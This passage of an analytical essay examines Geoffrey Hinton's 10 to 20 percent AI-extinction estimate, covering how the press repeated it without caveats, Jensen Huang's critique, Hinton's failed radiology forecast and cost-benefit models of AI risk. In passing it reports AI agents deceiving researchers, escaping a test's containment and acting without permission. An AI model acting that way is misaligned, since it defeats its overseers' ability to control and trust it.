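0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%.

In this example, the risk if nothing is done is 25 percent, so a reader who took the 15 percent for that risk would underestimate it. A reader who thought the 15 percent applied whatever people do might decide that safety work was pointless, though here it cuts the risk from 25 percent to 5 percent. If a government responded to the estimate by making sure the work was done, the risk would fall to 5 percent and the estimate would no longer apply, even though it had been correct when Hinton gave it.

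Hinton warned on CBS that an AI takeover was more likely if companies kept putting profit first, so his range probably averages over better and worse ways of developing AI. He hasn't said how likely he thinks each is.

It is unclear whether Hinton's estimate assumes that governments will adopt safety measures like those he has recently proposed. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese article about his October 2026 interview on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions, reports that he wants something like the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines. Before anybody could use a powerful new model, the company would have to show that it was safe, and outside experts would assess the evidence. According to Constantin, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists that same month in calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack. If Hinton expects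 governments to adopt such measures, his figure already includes their benefit, but if he only hopes they will, the measures could bring the risk below 10 percent.

He doesn't seem to expect much. According to 虎嗅网, he was slightly more optimistic after briefing US senators in September, but he pointed out that the senators who came were already concerned about AI. He thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare. That is a deadline for starting on safety, not a forecast of when people will die. In the invented example, two years without serious action would raise the estimate from 15 percent to 25 percent, even if AI had developed exactly as he expected.

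## How the figure came to be repeated as an expert estimate

When Hinton gives his 10 to 20 percent range in a long interview, he often adds that it is a guess. People who cite him later tend to keep the number and mention his Nobel Prize but leave out that he was guessing. Each part of the shorter version is true, but a reader could reasonably suppose that he worked out the number from his research.

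### What the prize rewarded

The Royal Swedish Academy's announcement singled out the Boltzmann machine, a neural network that Hinton developed in the 1980s with Terry Sejnowski, a physicist who had moved into neuroscience. It builds on a network that Hinton's co-laureate, John Hopfield, described in 1982. Every unit i is either on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = 0), and the connection between units i and j has a strength wᵢⱼ. Leaving out a term for each unit's own bias, every pattern of on and off units has an energy

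E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum covers each connected pair once. The network switches its units on and off at random, and in the long run it shows each pattern with a probability proportional to e^(−E). Ludwig Boltzmann used the same kind of formula in the nineteenth century for the molecules of a gas, which helps to explain why a computer scientist won a prize in physics.

With two units and a connection of strength zero, all four patterns are equally likely, so both units are on together 25 percent of the time. If the strength rises to 2, they are on together e²/(3 + e²) of the time, or about 71 percent. Training adjusts the strengths to fit a set of examples. It compares how often two units are on together when the network is given the examples with how often they are on together when it runs freely, and changes the connection in proportion to the difference. When the differences disappear,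 the network produces patterns much like the examples.

A Boltzmann machine therefore gets its probabilities from data. Hinton had no examples of AI takeovers from which to get his.

The prize is good evidence that he understood what neural networks could do long before most of his field, but not that he can forecast what companies and governments will do with them.

The prizewinning work itself shows that people with great technical insight can still predict badly. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton recalls that he and Sejnowski found their algorithm so elegant that they were convinced it had to be how the brain works. They thought it might win them the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. The algorithm proved valuable for machines, but nobody has shown that the brain uses it. Hinton similarly foresaw that AI would learn to read medical scans but was badly wrong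 about how soon it would replace radiologists.

Experts in other fields have also had difficulty with forecasting. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Specialists forecast events in their own field no better than well-informed people from outside it. This suggests that knowing a subject well isn't enough to make someone good at predicting it. It doesn't show that Hinton forecasts badly, because Tetlock's questions weren't about technology.

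If the prize does count in favour of Hinton's judgement, it arguably supports his estimate of more than 50 percent better than the 10 to 20 percent range. He told the Nobel interviewer that he had to be confident he was right to work on neural networks when everybody else said he was wrong, and that he was "very good at ignoring what other people say". He reached 10 to 20 percent by taking his colleagues' views into account, so articles that attach the prize to that range use his reputation to support a number that is only partly his own.

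The Nobel Prize can't have influenced Hinton's range, because he gave the range to METR in June 2024, about four months before he won. When the Nobel interviewer asked him about the risks in December, he didn't repeat it. The only probability he gave about AI was for when it would become smarter than people, and on whether it would take over he said, "We really don't know." Laureates also don't agree on a number. Demis Hassabis, who shared that year's chemistry prize for using AI to predict protein structures, has said only that the risk is above zero.

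### How the number travelled

In December 2024, the Guardian's report of the Today interview gave the range and introduced Hinton as that year's Nobel laureate in physics. In August 2025, CNN Business covered his proposal to give AI maternal instincts and mentioned in passing that Hinton, "a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist", had warned of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humans. By then, journalists were using the range to introduce him, as they did his former job at Google.

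Interviewers also quote the number to Hinton and ask him about it, as they did on Today, Newsnight and CNN and at the AI for Good summit. The next reporter can then cite a newer interview. These four answers add little information to what he said the first time, because he can agree with a familiar number without rethinking it, but together they look like four confirmations of his belief.

Wikipedia is more careful than most of the press. Its table of P(doom) estimates gives Hinton two entries, 10 to 20 percent as his "all-things-considered" estimate and more than 50 percent as his "independent impression", and links to the right minute of the METR recording. The editors chose those labels, and Hinton didn't use either term in the remarks they cite. But the table has no column for the outcome or the time window. Those details appear only in footnotes, which Hinton's entry lacks. The table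 also lists him among about 40 people, including a live streamer, two technology journalists and a podcast host, and their percentages appear to a casual reader to be the same kind of estimate.

Campaigners have chosen the higher of Hinton's two figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, the web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, introduces him by his Nobel Prize and Turing Award and quotes only "more than 50 percent". The page accurately calls this one of his "personal estimates", but a reader who doesn't know about his 10 to 20 percent estimate won't realise what "personal" excludes. A footnote warns that such numbers may not be "anywhere close to reality" and asks readers to treat them as reports of an emergency. Hinton defends his own range in a similar way, but campaigners had a reason to prefer the larger number because it makes the emergency look worse.

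On 25 February, Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that many experts, including Hinton, had told him there was "a real chance that human beings could lose control to AI" (Congressional Record, 2026). He gave neither figure, although his speech included many other numbers, such as $670 billion of spending on data centres and the loss of 47 percent of truck drivers' jobs. The Kashmir Reader later reported that Sanders had cited Hinton, "the Nobel Prize-winning 'godfather of AI'", in a statement on X, and the article also gave the 10 to 20 percent range. Its wording leaves it unclear whether the range came from Sanders' post or from the newspaper.

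*Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity*, an AI-written account of a Senate panel published by Citizen Portal, refers to "external estimates" of a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe, "often cited publicly by figures such as Jeffrey Hinton". This misspells Hinton's name and would lead readers to think he was quoting someone else's finding rather than giving his own guess. A researcher on the panel reportedly said that the people giving these estimates were "not exaggerating". Citizen Portal warns that its summaries contain mistakes, so the wording may come from the AI system rather than the witness.

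### September 2026

Coxon's resignation on 8 September gave such percentages a far larger audience. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the posts two days later with their view counts. Coxon's warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade had 24.1 million views, and Hubinger's reply, with its figure of more than 10 percent, had 40.2 million. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI told Hubinger that he didn't know his own probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. His post had 506,000 views, about an eightieth as many as Hubinger's. Hubinger probably drew more views largely because he was senior and replied earlier, but giving a number that fits in a headline may also have helped.

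Journalists then looked for people who could say whether Hubinger was exaggerating. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. On Newsnight, Hinton called Hubinger's 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate". Zeteo reported that he had called it reasonable, which is slightly closer to an endorsement. 凤凰网 ran a Chinese report with a headline saying that a 10 percent chance of extinction was not scaremongering, but further down it included his remark that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

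Axios published two articles that week that treated the range differently. Its 9 September explainer on how AI could kill everyone called Hinton an "AI godfather" without mentioning his Nobel Prize. It quoted his August remarks about wild guesses and gut feelings in full and linked to CNN's transcript. The link ends in a tag that ChatGPT adds to pages it recommends, so an AI system may have helped to find the caveat. The later article, on the debate breaking out of the AI world, called him "the Nobel-winning 'godfather of AI'" and gave the range without the caveat, as evidence that influential people had shared Hubinger's position for years. A caveat would have weakened that point, though the article did explain that a percentage can stand for great uncertainty inside an AI laboratory.

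In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argued that Hubinger's figure rested on his reputation instead of data, and that readers were being asked "to trust the source, not the method". The argument applies equally to Hinton's estimate. But Shendruk also accidentally made Hubinger's forecast more alarming. After quoting him correctly, she restated it as a greater than 10 percent chance of destruction by 2030. Hubinger had said within the next decade, and Coxon had mentioned the end of the current one. Ten percent spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year, while the same total by the end of 2030 requires about 2.4 percent a year.

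Within days, growing numbers of lawmakers in Congress called for new rules in response to Coxon and Hubinger, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Sanders invited senators from both parties to hear Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra on 16 September. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cited Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent "within three decades" in its preview of the event and mentioned his Nobel Prize. The three decades came from the December 2024 reports, but in the week of the preview Hinton told the BBC that the danger was perhaps ten years away or less.

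No public account establishes whether Hinton used the figure in the briefing. Common Dreams called the event a hearing, which would normally produce a transcript, but Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, described it as a private one-hour session. Reports of what he said outside the room don't include a percentage. Ma reports that he told reporters Congress might have only one year left to act. According to an automatic summary in a Greek account by Fourlis (2026), *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he also wanted a law requiring shut-off mechanisms in advanced models, and Senator Rand Paul objected that this might harm innovation. Hinton later said that the comparison with the approval of medicines was one argument that resonated with the senators. That argument doesn't depend on whether the risk is 10 or 20 percent, because regulators require safety tests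 for drugs without first estimating the chance that a new drug will be a disaster.

### Twelve texts compared

By October 2026 the reports had also begun to include a history of the number. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), on Hinton's reply to Jensen Huang, dates his 10 percent estimate to 2023 and says he raised it a year later. The 2023 date fits Kevin Roose's *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric*, a December 2023 New York Times article that gave Hinton's estimate as a 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years without strong regulation of AI. The supposed increase goes back to the December 2024 headlines.

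The table covers this article and eleven others that cite at least one of Hinton's numbers. It records what each article includes in its passage about him.

| Text | Number | Names the Nobel Prize | Keeps "gut" or "guess" | Links to the interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, December 2024 | 10–20% | Yes | No | Not known |
| CNN Business, August 2025 | 10–20% | Yes | No | Not known |
| Online encyclopedia's table | 10–20% and over 50% | Yes | No | Yes |
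| *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* | Over 50% | Yes | No | Not known |
| Kashmir Reader | 10–20% | Yes | No | Not known |
| Citizen Portal | 10–20% | No | No | Not known |
| Axios, explainer | 10–20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Axios, on the wider debate | 10–20% | Yes | No | Not known |
| Common Dreams | 10–20% | Yes | No | Not known |
| Zeteo | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| 凤凰网, September 2026 | 10% | Yes | No | No |
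| 凤凰网, October 2026 | 10–20% | No | No | No |

Eight of the twelve sources mention Hinton's Nobel Prize, and only one keeps either of the two words. The links are known for five of the sources, and three of those five link to the interview.

These twelve texts came from searches for Hinton and his number, so they don't represent the press as a whole. Half date from September and October 2026. Even in a random sample, one in twelve would be compatible with a true share from under 1 percent to about 38 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). The texts also aren't independent of other outlets' choices. For example, the September 凤凰网 report relays Business Insider, and Common Dreams took the news of the Senate briefing from Axios.

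Only one of the twelve texts includes the word "gut" or "guess", and it is one of the four that don't mention the Nobel Prize. This is too little evidence to conclude that mentioning the prize leads writers to drop the caveat, because a single caveat would fall among those four a third of the time even if the two were unrelated.

Some texts may lack the word "guess" because Hinton didn't say it, not because a journalist removed it. Six rely on Today, METR, Newsnight or the October Guardian interview, and he isn't known to have used either word on those occasions. Both 凤凰网 articles kept a different caveat, that nobody knows how to estimate the risk or that he wasn't predicting anything. If those count, three of the twelve texts include some warning from Hinton about his number. The clearest omissions are in the five texts that present the range as his standing view without tying it to any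 interview: CNN Business, the Kashmir Reader, Citizen Portal, Common Dreams and the later Axios article.

### Lost qualifications and repetition

Researchers have measured how caution is lost between scientists and newspapers in medicine, where they can compare each story with a published paper. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the original papers and with 668 news stories. Among other things, they recorded how strongly each text claimed that one thing causes another, so changing "is linked to" to "causes" counted as exaggeration.

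A third of the press releases made stronger causal claims than the papers. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81 percent of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it didn't. Most of the overstatement in the news therefore seems to have already been in the releases, though the study was observational and can't prove that they caused it.

Hinton's range has no paper or press release behind it, so there is no original text to check for exaggeration. The closest equivalent is an earlier news article, which later writers copy. If each retelling of a caveat had an 18 percent chance of losing it, and nobody went back to the interview to restore it, only about 37 percent of accounts would still have it after five retellings (0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37). The 18 percent comes from health news and might be quite wrong for Hinton, but the calculation shows how a caveat could vanish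 from most accounts even if every writer were fairly careful, while the number would survive because without it there would be nothing to cite.

Repetition may also make a claim seem truer. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino tested this in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). They gave students 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each was true. Twenty of the statements, some true and some false, appeared in all three sessions. The average rating for these rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while the ratings for statements that appeared only once didn't rise.

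The effect was half a point on a seven-point scale, for trivia that the students mostly had no reason to care about, and it's hard to say what that implies for a claim as startling as human extinction. Newspapers usually repeat the sentence "Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance", which is true. Readers who come to believe it more firmly make a mistake only if they infer that the chance is 10 to 20 percent. Hasher and her colleagues didn't test whether repetition encourages that inference.

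A fairly cheap experiment could test whether coverage of Hinton's figure misleads readers about its basis. Researchers would randomly assign readers one of four versions of a short article, with or without a mention of his Nobel Prize and with or without the words "which he calls a guess". They would then ask readers how likely extinction is and what they think the number is based on. If readers who saw the prize but not the caveat answered "a calculation" more often than the others, leaving out the caveat would be misleading people. If all four groups answered alike, critics of the coverage would have a much weaker case.

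### The case for repeating it

Reporters can fairly reply that they are doing their job. Hinton is well informed, he chose to give a number, and they usually attribute it to him. Identifying him as a Nobel laureate tells readers who he is, as identifying someone as a former minister would. He has had plenty of chances to withdraw the range and hasn't. He repeated it in October 2026, the month after Huang attacked it.

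Leaving the number out would have drawbacks too. Sanders' "real chance" could mean 2 percent or 60 percent, so a senator who wanted to know how worried Hinton was would have learned less from the speech than from a headline. No choice of number is neutral either. A newspaper that replaced 10 to 20 percent with "more than 50 percent" would be closer to Hinton's own reasoning but further from the estimate he recommends to others.

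The defence is weaker when a writer uses the range as corroboration, as the later Axios article did. Quoting Hinton to show that Hubinger's figure is sound requires a reason to think Hinton's is sound too, whereas reporting his opinion requires only that he said it. Hinton's Nobel Prize is a much weaker reason than it seems. Readers also need to know that both men are guessing, and that people who work on the same problem may have influenced each other.

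Axios' explainer covered Hinton's remarks to CNN in 20 words, and adding the caveat "which he calls a guess" would take only five more. But "guess" can also mislead, since some readers will think he picked a number at random. A better short version might be that Hinton, who helped invent the technology, guesses 10 to 20 percent and thinks nobody can calculate it.

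## The charge that the figure is unscientific, and Hinton's reply

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, would like Hinton to stop giving the number. Ezra Klein asked him about it on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast, in an episode published on 23 September 2026. Huang answered that the 10 percent figure was "not grounded on science" or on research. Scribner also quotes him as saying that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" and that such predictions "are hurtful". Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang called Hinton's warning irresponsible and brought up Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists. Constantin quotes Huang as saying, "All of his predictions have been wrong."

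Nvidia is the largest maker of AI chips, so Huang could lose a lot if governments slowed AI down. That is a reason to check his arguments, but they could still be right.

### Research, authority and harm

The 10 to 20 percent figure doesn't come from a study, and Hinton himself calls it a wild guess. But some of his reasons for worrying are things people have observed, such as AI agents that broke out of a test and deceived researchers. He is guessing when he turns those observations into a percentage.

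In July, Huang told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". This implies a probability close to zero, and no research supports that estimate either. He sounded more like Hinton in an earlier interview covered by TechSpot, where he said that nobody really knows how AI will affect our lives and gave no direct answer about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI destroys humanity.

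Huang is also right that a scientist's guess isn't a scientific finding, but this is mainly a criticism of newspapers that cite Hinton's Nobel Prize to support his estimate.

Huang told Klein that talk of doom could scare young people away from college, since they would expect AI to take the jobs they were studying for. That fear has little to do with extinction, and the harm he describes doesn't bear on whether Hinton's estimate is correct, because a forecast can be harmful and true. If warnings like Hinton's do put people off studying, Hinton has a reason to choose his words carefully, but if he is right about the danger, keeping quiet could do far more harm.

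### The radiology forecast

Huang's best evidence is a remark Hinton made in 2016 at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, as quoted by Data Skeptic. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, but added that "it might be ten years".

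The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found the argument compelling. He recalls that neither Yoshua Bengio nor Richard Sutton, who were on stage with Hinton, objected. Hinton, however, called the occasion "just a lecture at a hospital" in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), an interview for the podcast Big Technology, and said he hadn't thought of it as a public statement. He may have said the same thing at both a hospital and the conference, but a video of the conference exists.

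Later accounts often leave out the ten years. In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) describes a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021, which is a stronger claim than Hinton made.

At the five-year mark, AI had not caught up. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, published in 2022, tested a commercial AI system on ten mock versions of one part of the exam that British radiologists must pass. Candidates have 35 minutes to interpret 30 X-rays and must get at least 27 right. The system passed only two of the mock exams, even after the researchers excluded the kinds of images it couldn't interpret. Recently qualified radiologists passed four on average.

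The ten-year deadline fell in 2026, when radiology was short of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10 percent in ten years. Employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May, and the average salary was $571,000 in 2025. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, went from about 260 radiologists to more than 400 while the department adopted over 250 AI models.

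Hinton was closer to right about how well AI would read scans. Knowable Magazine says he correctly predicted that AI would match or exceed radiologists at some tasks, and reports that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices cleared by American regulators are for radiology. But most of these systems look for one thing in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to do a day's work.

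Gans separates Hinton's prediction about reading scans, which was within his expertise, from the advice to stop training people, which also depended on how hospitals work. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images. They spend the rest supervising scans, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients. American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be liable if an AI missed a tumour.

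Hinton has admitted the mistake more than once. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. A year later he told Big Technology that cheaper readings had led doctors to order more scans, so there was more work to share. He said he had also based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a post where he only read scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. That may be true, but if nobody sets a new deadline, it is easy to defend almost any failed forecast by saying that only the timing was wrong.

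The radiology episode gives some support to Huang's claim about harm. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* describes a period in which radiology seemed too risky a career, though the number of American medical students choosing diagnostic radiology then nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, today's shortage of radiologists would be much worse. Hinton did the damage by calling his forecast "completely obvious" and telling people to act on it at once, whereas he is far less certain about extinction.

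The mistake should still make people somewhat more sceptical of his 10 to 20 percent. Hinton underestimated how much payment rules, liability and the other tasks in a job can slow the adoption of AI, and similar obstacles may keep people in charge of armies and power grids for longer than he expects. These obstacles would do less to stop an AI that acts without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

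### What a short record can show

Hinton's early confidence in neural networks proved clearly right, which is enough to disprove Huang's statement that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* traces today's language models to a method he proposed in 1986 for predicting the next word in a sequence.

Taken literally, Huang's statement would also be bad news. Hinton's estimate implies an 80 to 90 percent chance that humanity survives, so if he were always wrong, survival would be the unlikely outcome. Huang presumably meant that Hinton exaggerates. The record is more mixed than that:

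| Hinton's forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Neural networks will succeed (from the 1970s) | They did |
| AI will read scans better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten (2016) | Wrong at five years, true of some tasks at ten |
| General-purpose AI is 20 to 50 years away (until shortly before 2023) | Hinton dropped this as too slow |
| AI will manipulate people and write code to change itself (2023) | Agents have deceived researchers and escaped a test, though not by rewriting themselves |

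Hinton's forecast for AI in radiology was too early and his forecast for general-purpose AI was too late, so he hasn't always overestimated how quickly AI would progress.

Hinton made the forecast about manipulation in an October 2023 interview with 60 Minutes, saying AI systems would be "very good at convincing people" because they would have learned from Machiavelli and every novel ever written (Fortune (2024) quotes the passage). In October 2026 he told the Guardian that people had recently dismissed rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". The Hugging Face attack counts in his favour. But a warning without a date can never be proved wrong, so it deserves less credit than a forecast with a deadline.

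A few cases are weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. Suppose a good forecaster is right 70 percent of the time and a poor one 40 percent. Two successes and one failure have a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 for the good forecaster and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 for the poor one, so the record favours the good one by about 1.5 to 1. With one more failure, it favours the poor one by about 1.3 to 1. The choice of which forecasts to count can therefore change the result. Hinton's defenders would start with his forecasts about neural networks and the rogue agents, while Huang started with the one about radiologists.

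These cases are not a random sample. People remember the coyote forecast because it was so confident and failed so visibly, and they remember Hinton's work on neural networks because it won him a Nobel Prize. Few people have heard of the other scientists who were just as stubborn about ideas that failed.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) makes a broader version of Huang's complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He argues that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. This argument applies to Huang too, and it might justify discounting what an AI company's staff say about next year's products. It is a weaker reason to discount Hinton, who left the industry in 2023.

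### The bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing

Hinton answered Huang in the Guardian interview of 13 October 2026 with his comparison to a bus that nobody would board. He said he was pointing to a serious risk rather than making a specific prediction, and that "you don't get a second chance" if AI takes over.

Hinton's reply is a fair answer to the complaint about failed predictions. A doctor who tells a patient that an operation has a 10 percent death rate isn't predicting that the patient will die. But his reply doesn't answer Huang's other objection, that nothing scientific supports the 10 percent. A probability is still a claim about the future, and it can be much too high.

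The bus argument would work just as well with a far smaller number. A commuter who took ten rides a week on a bus with a 1 percent chance of crashing per ride would have nearly a 10 percent chance of a crash every week, and nobody would accept that either. The comparison is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it can't show that the risk is 10 percent. Someone who believes the risk is 1 percent, a figure Hinton called silly, could make the same argument.

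The bus comparison also leaves out the reason for the trip. Anyone would refuse a 10 percent risk of a crash to get to the shops, but a person escaping a wildfire might accept it. AI could lead to cures for diseases that will otherwise kill people now alive, and someone who is dying may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse.

A passenger can also usually wait for a safer bus. Hinton's proposals resemble repairing the bus more than staying at home. He wants research into making AI care about people, and proof of safety before companies release powerful models. He also thinks AI is too useful for anyone to stop, so "don't get on" isn't really his advice. Refusing to use AI wouldn't protect an individual from an AI-caused extinction, so governments have to make the decision.

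### When the exact number matters

A government could start by comparing the cost of a safety measure with the loss it can expect to prevent. If the chance of extinction is p, the loss from extinction is L, and a measure costing C removes a fraction f of the risk, the measure is worth its cost when

p × f × L > C.

The example below sets the loss from extinction at 100 and measures everything else on the same scale. All the costs and effects are invented.

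| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Loss prevented if p is 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety tests | 0.1 | 20% | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| A long delay | 5 | 40% | 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| A permanent ban | 30 | 90% | 0.9 | 9 | 18 | 45 |

Safety tests are worth their cost in every column, so a government that was considering only those could stop arguing about Hinton's number. Huang's own views illustrate this. He told Klein that he supported outside safety auditors, and that if AI laboratories had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He and Hinton could agree on both without agreeing on a probability. (Huang also expects the computing power used for evaluating AI to grow tenfold, which would be good for Nvidia.)

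The long delay is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is above 12.5 percent, so it is well justified at the top of Hinton's range but a mistake at the bottom. The ban is worthwhile only above 33 percent, which is higher than Hinton's public range but lower than his private estimate.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), with economic growth as the benefit of the ride. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g each year but carries a yearly extinction risk δ for as long as people use it. People choose how many years, T, to use AI before they stop for good and keep the wealth it has brought. They want to maximise

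e^(−δT) × u(c).

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years. The second, u(c), is the well-being people get from their consumption c, which by then is e^(gT) times what it was at the start. Using AI for a little longer is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption.

Jones takes v to be about 6 in the United States today, based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, another year of it raises consumption by 10 percent, while the added risk is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. People should therefore continue. But v rises as they get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them relative to staying alive. They should stop when v reaches g/δ, which here is 10.

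How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should continue for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times as rich and have run a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, each year's risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, and they should never start. Jones also tried a version where extra wealth loses its value faster (u(c) is a constant minus 1/c). With a yearly risk of 1 percent, people should then stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

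Jones didn't use Hinton's estimate, but a ten-year probability converts easily into a constant yearly risk. The table keeps Jones's 10 percent growth and his value for v.

| Chance of extinction within ten years of using AI | Years to continue, logarithmic version | Years to continue, if wealth loses its value faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 935 | 27 |
| 5% | 135 | 11 |
| 10% | 35 | 4 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
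| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The two ends of Hinton's range lead to opposite decisions. At 10 percent, people should use AI for years or decades, but above about 15 percent, they shouldn't start using it at all. The gap between 20 percent and 50 percent is a much bigger disagreement, but the decision is the same at both figures.

The period matters as much as the percentage. If the 20 percent covers 30 years instead of ten, the yearly risk is 0.74 percent, and the best choice in the logarithmic version is to continue for 74 years instead of never starting.

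This table is not a sound basis for policy, because the 10 percent growth rate is as much a guess as Hinton's risk, and the model assumes that the danger ends when people decide to stop. Jones also found that people should accept much larger risks if AI would lengthen their lives, because they would then be weighing lives against lives and not just against money. But the model does show, as Hinton's bus comparison does not, that someone who accepts his 10 percent can still coherently want AI to be developed if the benefits are large enough.

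### A critic who doubts the danger

Cantrill doesn't fear for humanity "at the (metaphorical!) hands of a computer program", and he thinks Huang let Klein off too lightly. In his view, Hinton went wrong about radiologists because he didn't know what they do, and people who predict catastrophe from AI repeat that mistake on a larger scale. A catastrophe usually involves a long chain of events in several fields, which is why American air-crash investigators send a team of different specialists. Cantrill wants people who worry about AI-designed viruses to ask experts on making viruses, and people who worry about hacking to ask security experts. He says the security experts will point out that OpenAI's agents escaped through an ordinary failure of containment.

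As an example of how to do it properly, he recommends *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND. They consulted 11 colleagues, six of them experts in biotechnology, and left out AI experts because they didn't want to predict what AI would be able to do.

Cantrill is right that Hinton has no special knowledge of viruses or nuclear weapons, but the RAND report supports Cantrill's case less than he suggests. The report looked at nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate, and concluded that causing human extinction would be extremely hard but that it couldn't rule it out. It also couldn't conclude that the probability is low, because that depends on how capable AI becomes, which the report had set aside. Hinton knows more than RAND's researchers about AI's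 capabilities and less about the three threats, so a good estimate would need both kinds of expert.

It isn't very reassuring either that the containment failure was ordinary. Accidents often begin with ordinary failures, and this one happened at a leading AI company. An AI much smarter than people could also look for the least defended route, even if no specialist had thought to study it.

### Critics who accept the danger or reject any percentage

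Isaac King takes the danger seriously but would drop the term P(doom), because people use it for several different questions. A percentage for one precise question, such as Jones's yearly risk, avoids that problem.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger version of Huang's case in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that a government can rely on a probability if it comes from a record of similar events, as an insurer's does, or from a well-tested theory. Estimates of extinction by AI have neither basis, so a government that restricted people's freedom because of such an estimate would be acting on a judgement it couldn't justify to citizens who disagreed. They prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low.

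That advice works for measures like the safety tests above, which are worth doing whether the probability is 1 percent or 50. It doesn't help with the long delay, where the right decision depends on the probability whether or not anyone estimates it. On Jones's assumptions, a government that lets companies go ahead is betting that the yearly risk is below about 1.7 percent, and it has no better record or theory to support that bet than Hinton has for his estimate.

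## How the figure compares with surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect many people's estimates by a fixed procedure, known as elicitation. Everyone answers the same written question about the same outcome, usually with a stated deadline, whereas Hinton has answered whatever each interviewer asked. Collecting many answers also shows how widely informed people differ. Some organisers ask for written reasons, pay for accuracy, and add questions that will be settled within a few years, so that they can check at least those forecasts.

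### What AI researchers said in 2023

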